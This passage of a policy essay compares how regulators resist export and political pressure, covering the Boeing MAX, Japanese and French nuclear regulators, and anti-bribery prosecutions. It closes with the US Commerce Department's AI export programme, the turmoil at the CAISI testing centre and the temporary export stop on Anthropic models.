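Internal documents and interviews establish that delegation failed, but the evidence of export pressure on the FAA is circumstantial. Boeing has private shareholders, and the government supports its foreign sales through diplomacy and the Export-Import Bank. Lion Air's 2011 order for 230 aircraft, including 201 MAXs, was worth $22 billion and was Boeing's largest until then. President Obama attended the signing in Bali and credited the bank with helping secure the deal. The bank had also guaranteed loans for Boeing aircraft that Ethiopian Airlines bought before it acquired the MAX.

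The timing makes it less likely that export credit influenced the certification. From July 2015 to May 2019, the Export-Import Bank's board had too few members to approve large deals. That period covers the MCAS redesign, the certification and both crashes. Diplomatic and political interest in Boeing continued. Boeing's chief executive called President Trump on March 12, 2019, to vouch for the MAX, and Trump announced the grounding the next day. No public evidence shows that anyone told the FAA to delay the grounding to protect foreign sales.

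Rivalry with Airbus can explain most of Boeing's conduct without any export policy. Boeing had promised Southwest, an American airline, a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. The company would therefore have wanted to play down MCAS even if it had sold the aircraft only at home. Its conduct still affected foreign customers such as Lion Air, which Boeing talked out of simulator training in 2017.

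The export stakes have since grown. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced trade deals in which Japan would buy 100 Boeing aircraft and Indonesia, where Lion Air is based, would buy 50. A grounding or a tighter production limit could now delay deliveries that the President had negotiated. The FAA raised the limit and let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again after these deals, just as Boeing was increasing production. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect that the deals influenced the FAA, but does not prove it. The FAA's handling of the MAX 7 and MAX 10 is evidence against such influence, because it kept both waiting for another year or more although Boeing badly wanted to deliver them.

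## Rules meant to protect regulators, and how well they have worked

In 1996 Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote air commerce, but two decades later FAA managers were still siding with Boeing against their own specialists. Governments have also tried to protect regulators by moving them to a separate ministry, fixing their leaders' terms, securing their funding, setting up separate expert institutes, requiring them to publish findings and inviting foreign regulators to review them. The strictest rule forbids prosecutors to consider the national economic interest, but it does not apply to safety regulators.

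### Japan before Fukushima

From 2001 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the economy and trade ministry (METI), regulated Japan's power reactors. According to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, METI set up NISA within the agency that planned the national energy supply.

The Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body in Japan's Cabinet Office, rechecked the licensing reviews done by the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). Japan had strengthened the commission after a 1999 accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers. After the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) admitted falsifying safety records, Japan also created the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), a separate expert body that carried out some of the inspections from 2003.

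In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactor cores melted. Japan's parliament appointed the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which held 900 hours of hearings. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports the commission's conclusion that the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator, NISA, amounted to regulatory capture. The commission found that both had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the danger, but gave it no specific instructions to act.

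The additional bodies did not prevent this, partly because they depended on the system they were supposed to check. JNES worked almost exclusively for NISA. The Nuclear Safety Commission could make recommendations, but METI's minister only had to consider them. NISA also acted on authority delegated by that minister, so a warning from any of the three bodies could end up with the person responsible for energy supply.

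### The new authority

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA in September 2012. Parliament attached it to the Environment Ministry but gave it the power to make its own decisions. The prime minister appoints the chairman and four commissioners with the consent of both houses. They serve five-year terms, and the prime minister can dismiss them only on grounds listed in the law. The law also restricts staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power, because officials who expect to return to METI might hesitate to oppose it. In 2014 the NRA absorbed JNES, so it no longer had to get its expertise from a separate body.

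The rule on staff does not keep out people from the industry. CNIC (2026), an anti-nuclear citizens' group, found that the NRA had taken on many more employees on loan from private companies since 2012. Some came from companies the NRA regulated, or from their subcontractors, and worked in its licensing departments. They are not allowed to handle their own employer's cases, and CNIC accepts that they are only a small share of the NRA's 1,064 staff. The NRA also needs people who have worked in a power plant. But an engineer who will return to a utility in two years has some reason to avoid antagonizing it.

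Moving a regulator to a separate ministry protects only the decisions that the law leaves with the regulator. The 2012 reforms limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years if the NRA approved. In 2023 Parliament moved the decision on extensions back to METI, whose minister now decides, and let reactors add time that they spent shut down for safety reviews. The NRA still has to approve each ageing reactor's safety plan at least every ten years. Its commissioners backed the 2023 change by four votes to one. The geologist Akira Ishiwatari voted against it, arguing that no new scientific finding justified it and that it did not improve safety. NRA officials had already discussed the change with METI in private meetings, although the NRA holds its formal discussions in public.

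### The first refusal

On November 13, 2024, the NRA refused to let the Japan Atomic Power Company restart its Tsuruga 2 reactor. *NRA Determines That Tsuruga-2 Does Not Meet Regulatory Standards* (2024), published by the nuclear industry association JAIF, reports that Tsuruga 2 was the first reactor to fail a review under the 2013 safety standards. The review took almost nine years, partly because the company had rewritten some of its geological data and made errors in other parts.

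The NRA objected because it could not rule out that a fault near the reactor had moved within roughly the past 120,000 years, or that the fault connected to a zone of crushed rock directly under the reactor building. It therefore ruled against the company even though nobody had proved that the fault was active.

This burden of proof may have helped the NRA as much as its legal independence did. If its geologists had thought there was a 20 percent chance that the fault was active and ran under the reactor, the NRA could still have refused the restart, because the company had to rule the danger out. It would have had to approve the restart if it had needed to prove the danger itself. Areva had a similar burden over the steel at Flamanville, but French law allowed ASN to make an exception.

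Four of the five commissioners who started the review had left by the end, but all five then in office agreed on the refusal, which suggests the result did not depend on one stubborn person. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA)'s public meetings and records had also made it harder to drop the objection quietly. Its *Convention on Nuclear Safety National Report of Japan* (2025) says that the public can attend review meetings or watch them online, and that the NRA publishes the documents and minutes.

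The NRA's refusal to let Tsuruga 2 restart is good evidence of independence in practice, because the government wanted more reactors running. But it was an easier decision than some others would have been, since Tsuruga 2 had not run since 2011 and the refusal cut off no electricity. The company said it was "deeply disappointed" and would apply again. By March 2025 the NRA had accepted applications for 27 reactors, and 14 of them were back in commercial operation.

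Tsuruga also provides little evidence of how the NRA would act if exports were at stake. The NRA was protecting Japanese people from a geological fault in Japan, and the memory of Fukushima strengthened its position. Its objection was to the site, not the reactor's design, so a foreign customer buying the same model would have had no reason to cancel. Japan's plans to build reactors in Vietnam, Turkey and Britain all collapsed between 2016 and 2020, so the NRA has not had to decide whether to publish a defect that could end a major reactor sale. It also had no vote in the export-credit check that Japan adopted in 2015.

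### What visiting regulators can see

In June 2007, four years before Fukushima, a team of foreign regulators spent six days in Japan examining NISA at the country's invitation. The peer review was part of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, led the team, and Jukka Laaksonen of Finland was his deputy. Other members came from the United States, Britain, Germany and elsewhere.

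The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) concluded that NISA was "effectively independent" of the energy agency that promoted nuclear power, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. The team noted that the minister had a legal duty to put safety first in any conflict. It also listed NISA's programme for managing relationships, including those with industry, as a best practice.

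The reviewers were experienced and had no obvious reason to flatter Japan. But in such a review, the host government chooses the scope and supplies a self-assessment. The reviewers compare its laws and practices with IAEA standards, interview officials and may watch an inspection. The IAEA describes the review itself as neither an inspection nor an audit. Reviewers can find an unclear law or a missing procedure this way, but they are much less likely to learn that a regulator has known about a tsunami risk for a year and done nothing, unless someone tells them.

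The 2007 mission did find problems with inspections, but Japan never acted on them, according to Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who helped the next team in 2016 (Associated Press, 2016). The 2016 team praised the new NRA but raised concerns about inspections again, and about staff skills. This time Parliament changed the law, and a new inspection system started in 2020. The reviewers' advice was probably more useful to a regulator that already wanted to improve.

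The IAEA reviewed Japan again from January 26 to February 6, 2026, and sent its report on May 6, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). In March, before the report arrived, Japan's ambassador cited the mission as confirming that Japan had further strengthened its regulatory framework (Kaifu, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). He may well be right, since the NRA has far more authority than NISA had. But the 2007 verdict shows that a favourable review is weak evidence that a regulator can resist its government or industry.

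The reliability of IAEA reviews matters for exports because lenders and suppliers use them to judge importing states. If an official in Tokyo used a review to decide whether another country could regulate a Japanese reactor, the official would be trusting the same method the IAEA used when it approved of NISA, Japan's former nuclear regulator.

### France merges its experts with its regulator

On January 1, 2025, the French government merged the nuclear regulator, ASN, with a separate expert institute, IRSN, to form ASNR. It did this to prepare for building more reactors, whereas Japan had absorbed its expert body after an accident. Before the merger, ASN made the decisions and IRSN did most of the technical analysis. At Flamanville, for example, IRSN checked Areva's calculations about the carbon-rich steel.

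The separation had developed slowly. According to Fugit and Armand's *Rapport sur le projet de loi relatif à l'organisation de la gouvernance* (2024), the regulator had no experts of its own in the 1970s and relied on the Atomic Energy Commission, which also operated nuclear plants. In 1976 the government grouped the experts in an institute but left it attached to the commission, partly because unions feared the commission would be broken up. France created IRSN in 2002 and made ASN an independent authority in 2006.

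Jean-Luc Fugit, the member of parliament who presented the bill to the National Assembly, argued that a system split between ASN and IRSN had become too slow for the coming workload. President Macron had announced a new reactor programme in 2022, the old reactors needed reviews to keep running, and start-ups were proposing small reactors. ASN and IRSN had to negotiate a general agreement every five years, support it with nine further documents and agree priorities every year. They also ran separate crisis centres and competed for the same scarce specialists. Fugit added that the United States, Canada and Japan already kept experts and decision-makers in one body.

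Opponents worried mainly about disagreements between experts and decision-makers. An IRSN engineer could publish an awkward finding without ASN's approval, but after the merger the engineer's managers would belong to the body making the decision. Members of parliament also feared that research would suffer and that the new authority would publish expert opinions too late to influence anything. The bill's full title did not reassure them, because it described the reform as a response to the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry. A National Assembly committee removed the article creating ASNR in March 2024, but Parliament passed the merger that April.

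Ministers supervised IRSN, which weakened the case for its independence. ASN had stronger legal protection. Pierre-Marie Abadie, the government's candidate to lead the merged body, told members of parliament that the experts would gain independence by joining an authority that answered only to Parliament. He is right about ministers, but his argument does not answer the objection that experts may also need protection from managers.

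At his hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 4* (2024), Abadie complained that publishing each opinion as it was ready had created an "absolutely cacophonous" impression, and gave the Flamanville vessel head as an example. He preferred to publish the expert analysis, the advisory panel's opinion and the regulator's response together, and to do this at each main stage of reviews lasting years.

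Publishing an expert's finding only with the regulator's response would help readers understand the decision. But nobody outside could comment before the regulator had settled its position, and a foreign customer would hear about a problem later. ASNR could keep most of Abadie's benefit by publishing the separate opinions early, with a short note that no decision had been made.

It is too soon to tell whether the merger has weakened French regulation. In its first annual report, published in March 2026, ASNR still criticised the industry. It wrote that EDF's suppliers had weaknesses in quality, and that EDF's inspections had found more than 80 significant cracks in pipes across its reactors. After its experience at Flamanville, it also planned to check the manufacture of large components earlier. A better test will come when its experts oppose something its commissioners want to approve.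 The public might not learn of such a disagreement unless the experts' original wording remains in the published file.

### A chairman from the waste agency

Abadie's own appointment caused a second dispute. He was running Andra, the state agency for radioactive waste, which had applied to ASN in January 2023 for permission to build a deep underground repository called Cigéo. Julie Laernoes, who examined his candidacy for the National Assembly committee, compared him to someone approving the building permit for his own house. She accepted that he was honest and qualified but urged her colleagues to vote against him.

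Abadie promised to take no part in any discussion or decision about Andra, Cigéo or the national waste plan, leaving those decisions to the other four commissioners. He estimated that this would affect only 1 or 2 percent of the opinions that ASN and IRSN produced. But Cigéo is one of the largest projects the regulator will judge, and Abadie, as chairman, would have to stay out of it for his whole term. Laernoes had already asked how Abadie could do the job fully if he stayed out of such a major subject. The staff who prepare the file will also know that Cigéo used to be Abadie's project.

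Under the French constitution, the two parliamentary committees could have blocked the chairman's appointment only with three-fifths of the votes cast, and they did not. The law gives him one six-year term, which the government can neither end early nor renew. He is therefore better protected than Christopher Hanson and Linda Keen were, whose governments removed them, and better protected than Portugal's Abel Mateus, who could hope for a second term. But a fixed term also keeps a poor choice in office for six years, even someone whose earlier work makes the public doubt the regulator.

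At the same hearing, Abadie answered questions about funding. ASN's outgoing chairman had warned that the merged authority would start €37 million short. The budget bill had restored €20 million, and the rest depended on tax rulings still under discussion. Abadie pointed out that an independent authority can at least complain to Parliament directly, while the head of a supervised institute has to accept the ministers' decision. But ASNR still depends on the government and Parliament for most of its money every year.

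Funding a regulator through industry fees does not make it independent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees, but Congress still decides how much it may spend, and President Trump's 2025 order capped what it could charge for a late review. A regulator that depends on fees also has a reason to keep applicants happy. The safest arrangement is probably a budget that the legislature fixes for several years, with fees paid to the treasury instead of the regulator.

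### A ban on considering the national economic interest

Unlike these protections, Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention limits the reasons officials may use. The convention, which governments signed in 1997, requires them to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials for business. A country that prosecutes its own exporter may lose the contract, so Article 5 bars investigations and prosecutions from being "influenced by considerations of national economic interest", by the possible effect on relations with another state, or by the identity of the suspect.

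Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which bars national economic interest from influencing foreign bribery cases, applies to police and prosecutors, not safety regulators. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has no equivalent rule, although safety regulators face a similar conflict when they have to enforce the law against a company whose exports the government wants to promote.

In 2004 Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) began investigating payments connected with Al-Yamamah, a series of arms sales to Saudi Arabia. The British government had signed the deal itself, and BAE Systems supplied the aircraft. In late 2005 BAE asked the attorney general, the government's chief legal adviser, to stop the investigation, arguing that it would damage relations with Saudi Arabia and lose Britain a very large order. The SFO continued. Article 5 may have helped, since it excludes both of BAE's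 arguments.

In 2006, when investigators at the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) were about to gain access to Swiss bank accounts, Saudi representatives threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism and to end talks about buying Typhoon fighters. Prime Minister Tony Blair urged the attorney general to consider the danger to national security, and the British ambassador told the SFO's director, Robert Wardle, that British lives were at risk. Wardle ended the investigation on December 14, 2006. The SFO said he had given no weight to commercial interests or to the national economic interest.

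Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and Campaign Against Arms Trade, challenged Wardle's decision. The High Court ruled for them in April 2008. Lord Justice Moses and Mr Justice Sullivan held that a prosecutor could give in to a threat only if there was no other choice, and that neither Wardle nor the government had shown this. They warned that giving in too readily would encourage more threats. They said it could also make people suspect the threat was a pretext, especially since ending the investigation avoided commercial and diplomatic trouble for the government.

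The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed the ruling that July. Lord Bingham reasoned that the law gave the decision to Wardle, and that the courts should ask only whether he had acted within his powers. Wardle had taken the threat seriously, consulted people who knew more about it and concluded that lives mattered more than the case. The Lords did not need to decide whether his decision broke Article 5 of the convention, because he had said he would have made the same decision even if it did. Parliament had not written Article 5 into British law, which made it harder for the campaigners to rely on it.

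Saudi Arabia ordered 72 Typhoons in 2007. The danger to British lives may have been real, and the threats do not show that Wardle lied about his reasons. But dropping the case served both security and the sale, and Article 5 covered only the sale. In 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in the United States to a conspiracy that included making false statements about its efforts to prevent bribery, and paid $400 million. American prosecutors had gone ahead although their government also needed Saudi help against terrorism.

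### The same rule in Canadian law

Canada wrote the ban into its criminal code in 2018, when Parliament allowed prosecutors to settle some cases with companies without a conviction but barred them from considering the national economic interest in foreign bribery cases. The law's first big test was SNC-Lavalin, a Montreal engineering company that had bought AECL's reactor business in 2011. Police had charged it with fraud and with bribing Libyan officials. In September 2018 the director of public prosecutions, Kathleen Roussel, decided not to offer it a settlement.

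Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and several officials then pressed the attorney general, Jody Wilson-Raybould, to reconsider, mentioning the jobs that might be lost if the company were convicted. They could cite the law itself, because one of its stated purposes was to reduce the harm to innocent employees. Lawyers could disagree about whether protecting 9,000 jobs at one company counts as a "national economic interest". Wilson-Raybould refused to intervene, and Trudeau moved her to another ministry in January 2019. That August, the federal ethics commissioner found that he had broken the conflict-of-interest law by trying to influence her.

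The prosecution continued under her successor. In December 2019 a subsidiary pleaded guilty to fraud and agreed to pay C$280 million. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, so the company avoided a bribery conviction, but the government did not get the settlement it wanted.

Another rule probably helped Roussel more than the ban did. An attorney general who wanted to instruct her in a particular case had to do so in writing and publish the instruction. Trudeau's officials could apply pressure informally, but the attorney general would eventually have had to sign an order naming the company. Wilson-Raybould refused to sign one, and her successor never issued one.

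### Would such a ban help safety regulators?

A ban would give the head of a safety agency legal grounds to resist pressure from a minister over an export order. It would also conflict directly with Trump's instruction that the NRC consider economic benefits, and with Britain's growth duty. If either country adopted it, Congress or Parliament would have to decide openly which rule took priority.

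The ban would need careful wording. Regulators often have good reasons to consider costs, since otherwise they could demand any improvement, however small, at any price. ASN considered the cost of a year's delay when it let EDF keep the old vessel head at Flamanville. A narrower rule could allow regulators to consider the cost of a repair but not the value of a sale, the customer's friendship with the government or who the manufacturer is. Even this rule would be hard to apply when the main cost of a repair is that the customer may cancel.

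The BAE case also suggests that ministers would soon describe a sale as a matter of energy security or an alliance, and sometimes they would be right. Canada needed medical isotopes in 2007, and a blanket ban on overruling the regulator would have left hospitals with no way to resolve the shortage. The more useful protection is to let ministers or Parliament overrule the regulator, but only through a published order that leaves the regulator's safety finding unchanged. If a minister wanted to ship the weak pressure vessel, the customer could then read what the inspector had found and who had decided to ship it anyway. Most ministers would hesitate to risk that embarrassment.

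### The safeguards compared

Most of these safeguards help with exports only if the law lets the regulator examine the exported product. The main exception is publishing the regulator's findings, because foreign customers can then read about defects it found at home.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ministry | Orders from the minister who promotes the industry | Parliament can move a decision back to that minister | Japan's 2023 law on reactor lifetimes |
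| Fixed terms | Dismissal over an unwelcome decision | The government still chooses who serves | Abadie's appointment in France |
| Independent funding | Budget cuts used as punishment | Politicians can still limit spending and fees | The NRC's capped fees |
| Separate expert institute | Managers suppressing a technical objection | The institute may depend on the regulator, or the government may abolish it | JNES in Japan, IRSN in France |
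| Published findings | Dropping an objection without explanation | Officials can talk privately first or publish too late | Tsuruga 2, and the NRA's private talks with METI |
| International peer review | Gaps in laws and procedures going unnoticed | Visitors may miss pressure that nobody mentions | NISA's review in 2007 |
| Ban on weighing economic interests | Openly commercial arguments | Ministers can give security as the reason | BAE and Saudi Arabia (prosecutors only) |

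## How the United States promotes AI exports and tests AI models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main American body for testing AI models, has almost none of these safeguards. It cannot order a developer to change a model or hold it back. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. The department's International Trade Administration promotes AI exports, and its Bureau of Industry and Security decides which of them need a licence. All three agencies answer to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

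Commerce's mandate is similar to the dual mandate that the Atomic Energy Commission had, except that CAISI does not grant or refuse licences. If CAISI finds a fault in an American model, it may be reporting the fault to a department that is trying to sell that model to foreign governments.

### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which told the Commerce Department to promote American AI abroad. The order's aim, as quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, is that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide".

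Commerce created the American AI Exports Program to carry out the order, and published the rules in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A group of companies led by an American one must offer a "full-stack" package, which includes everything a customer needs to use AI in five layers: hardware such as chips and servers, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for particular uses such as medicine or defence. The group does not need a buyer yet. If Commerce designates the package, it goes on a menu that American officials present to foreign governments and companies.

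Designation can bring introductions to foreign officials, advocacy for particular deals, a place at government events, priority when the companies apply for export licences, and referrals to federal lenders. Applicants may also request other help, including loans, guarantees and equity investment. Commerce does not promise any of this, and designation does not guarantee a licence or a sale.

Under Commerce's rules, American content should normally make up at least 51 percent of the value of a package's hardware, and Americans must normally own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model. Companies controlled from "countries of concern" cannot be members.

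The conditions do not include a test of how the model behaves. Commerce considers whether a package follows the programme's rules, advances the aims of the executive order, is consistent with national security and meets good cybersecurity standards. Applicants must describe their privacy and security measures. Good cybersecurity keeps intruders out of a system, but it does not show whether the model gives dangerous help or breaks into other systems. Commerce consults the State, War and Energy Departments and the White House science office about each package. The rules give no role to CAISI, although it is part of Commerce and tests AI models.

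Commerce describes the packages on the menu as "vetted". A foreign official may well take that to mean that the US government has tested the model, just as a Filipino official in 1980 might have assumed that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had judged the Westinghouse reactor safe. One could defend the programme by saying that it selects commercial offers and was never meant to certify safety. A test at the time of designation would also soon be out of date, because developers replace their models every few months. Even so, Commerce could avoid the misunderstanding by stating on the menu which model versions CAISI has tested, and for what.

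Officials describe the programme's purpose mostly in commercial and strategic terms. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said in the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) that it would "unlock global markets". Applications closed on June 30, 2026, and the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications.

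Commerce announced the first 33 designations on November 16 (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). By then it was calling the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because Trump prefers the term "Super Intelligence" to artificial intelligence. Nineteen companies lead the 33 groups, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. Applications opened on November 30 for a second phase, which lets companies seek support for a single foreign deal without offering all five layers.

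*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, June 2026) warns against using the programme to approve deals that the industry would pursue anyway. If many of the designated deals fit that description, the government's backing adds little to American sales, but the government would still look bad if a model it backed turned out to be unsafe.

### A testing body with a trade mission

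CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a 2023 order by President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it on June 3, 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. He set out its new mandate in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and said such standards would no longer limit innovators.

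Most of CAISI's mandate is about testing. It was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of dangers to national security, especially from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to compare American models with those of adversaries and look for hidden weaknesses in the adversaries' models. But Lutnick told it to represent the United States abroad as well and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and to help NIST secure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

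Suppose CAISI found and published evidence that a widely exported model would help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, despite the developer's safeguards. A foreign government could cite that evidence as a reason to require safety tests before any American model was sold in its country. CAISI would then have to argue against a rule that its own evidence supported. Even without pressure from a company or a minister, its staff could see that publishing had made another part of their job harder.

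The mandate is to oppose only regulation that is burdensome and unnecessary, which leaves some room for honest advice. A competent testing body may be right to tell a foreign government that a proposed test measures nothing useful. Foreign officials would still have trouble telling whether such advice was a technical judgement or a trade position.

CAISI did publish test results, but the examples named in NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* are assessments of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Z.ai. These may be accurate, but an unflattering report on a foreign competitor helps a department that promotes American exports, so it is weak evidence of independence. A critical report on an American model on the export menu would be much stronger evidence.

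### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, became CAISI's director. The White House forced him out after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had only then realised he had worked at Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*.

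There can be good reasons not to put a developer's former employee in charge of testing its models. France handled a similar conflict by having Pierre-Marie Abadie, the chairman of its nuclear regulator, recuse himself from decisions about his former agency. But the reported objection to Burns was about the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, and removing him signaled to his successor that a director's standing with the White House mattered more than doing the job.

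That successor was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. On May 5 the administration announced that CAISI had made voluntary agreements with developers to test new models before release, as the accounting firm EY notes. The developers were Google, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials soon told CAISI to take the announcement off its website while they finished an executive order on testing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by the Hindustan Times.

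Trump signed that order on June 2. About a week later, the same story reported, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and some resented the order for giving a new group work that CAISI already did. A White House spokeswoman answered that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the whole administration was "working closely together".

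No one has reported that the industry asked for the halt. OpenAI publicly argued for giving CAISI more money and duties. It may want competent tests because large customers abroad will want some evidence that a model is safe. It may also prefer CAISI, a civilian body that it knows well and that cannot delay a release, over security agencies that might delay one. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, warned instead that overzealous testing by anybody could slow the industry.

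Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily. Earlier that month the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a programme for sharing reports of software flaws among federal agencies. NDTV points out that the White House named Commerce as a participant but not CAISI, even though assessing cybersecurity risks is one of CAISI's tasks.

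By the autumn CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes an October plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said problems coordinating with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made AI decisions. Six months earlier, according to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre.

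*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported on November 8 that five months after the halt, the centre still had no permanent director and had not resumed publishing. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about this, but said Trump had set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

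Closer ties with the White House could help the centre. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute, and an interested president might find it more money. The White House might also consult its experts before making a decision instead of afterwards. But the informality of these ties is worrying, because an adviser's phone call asking for a finding to be softened might leave no record, whereas an official reporting through a formal channel would have one to point to.

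Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, describes a bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write the centre's duties into law, raise its budget to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State Department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth. But the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the War Department buys AI systems, so both have interests of their own. A law requiring the centre to publish its findings would probably do more good than moving it.

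### How Commerce stopped two models

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, Commerce used its export-control powers against Anthropic. Citing national security, it ordered the company to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models, Straight Arrow reported. Anthropic took both models offline. They came back on July 1, after Lutnick lifted the restrictions and said the company had dealt with the government's concerns.

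So the American government can stop an exported AI model quickly. It did so in a few days, while the French regulator spent years deciding about the steel at Flamanville.

CAISI knew the models best, but its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested at least one of the models only days before they went offline, and that Fall was briefed on what it could do. Commerce signed the order, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Commerce Secretary Lutnick appears to have had less influence than they did.

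It is reasonable to suspect that the order was a punishment rather than a safety decision, because the administration had already blacklisted Anthropic and dismissed a CAISI director for having worked there. But Mythos was good enough at cyberattacks to worry officials who had no quarrel with the company. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and nobody has reported a comparable feud with OpenAI. Retaliation alone is therefore a less likely explanation, though the feud could still have made officials quicker to act against Anthropic.

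A published evaluation would have helped settle the question. It could have described in general terms what the models were able to do, what Anthropic changed in June and whether the change worked. CAISI had the staff to write one, but the White House had stopped it from publishing. Foreign customers who lost access for nearly three weeks therefore had only Lutnick's word that there had been a problem and that it was gone.

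CAISI's lack of independence hurt Anthropic as well, although most complaints about weak regulators assume that the government wants to spare the company. If CAISI's finding had carried legal weight, Anthropic could have challenged it or shown that it had complied with it. Instead, the company had to satisfy a changing group of presidential advisers, whom its rivals could also try to influence. By November, Stan was citing reports that the administration was about to name Anthropic a national champion, along with Nvidia and OpenAI. The company's standing had evidently changed in five months without any public change in the test results.

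The June order also protected Americans rather than the people abroad who might need a safety regulator. Export controls exist mainly to keep foreigners from using American technology against the United States, and they are poorly suited to protecting foreigners from a faulty American product. If a model in an exported hospital system gave patients in another country dangerous advice, Commerce would have no obvious national-security reason to stop it. The NRC's rule for exported reactors has the same gap.

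Commerce has since removed a standing export control that it might have used more predictably. The Biden administration had imposed the control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. A rule effective November 19 formally deleted the control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary. To stop another model, Commerce would probably have to single out the company again.

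### The government's share of chip sales

The Commerce Department's decisions about AI chips can also bring in money directly. In August 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 chips sold in China in exchange for licences to sell them there. That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. In January 2026 the administration turned this into a 25 percent tariff on such chips entering the United States on their way to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government chose an import tax.

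At 25 percent, the government would collect about $2.5 billion on $10 billion of chips. An official who refused a licence for such a sale would therefore give up public revenue and displease Nvidia. The licence is supposed to depend on whether the chips would help China's armed forces, and a payment to the Treasury does not reduce that danger.

The government has not licensed every export that would earn it money. The November rule requires licences for chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The tariff does not apply to AI models, so it gives nobody at CAISI a reason to change a test result. The tariff matters because the same department now controls exports that earn the government money and oversees CAISI, which tests AI models for danger.

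In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security described its own November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually announce that others wrote their rules. The bureau, which is Commerce's export-control office, seems to have been in much the same position as CAISI, with others in the government making a decision in its field.

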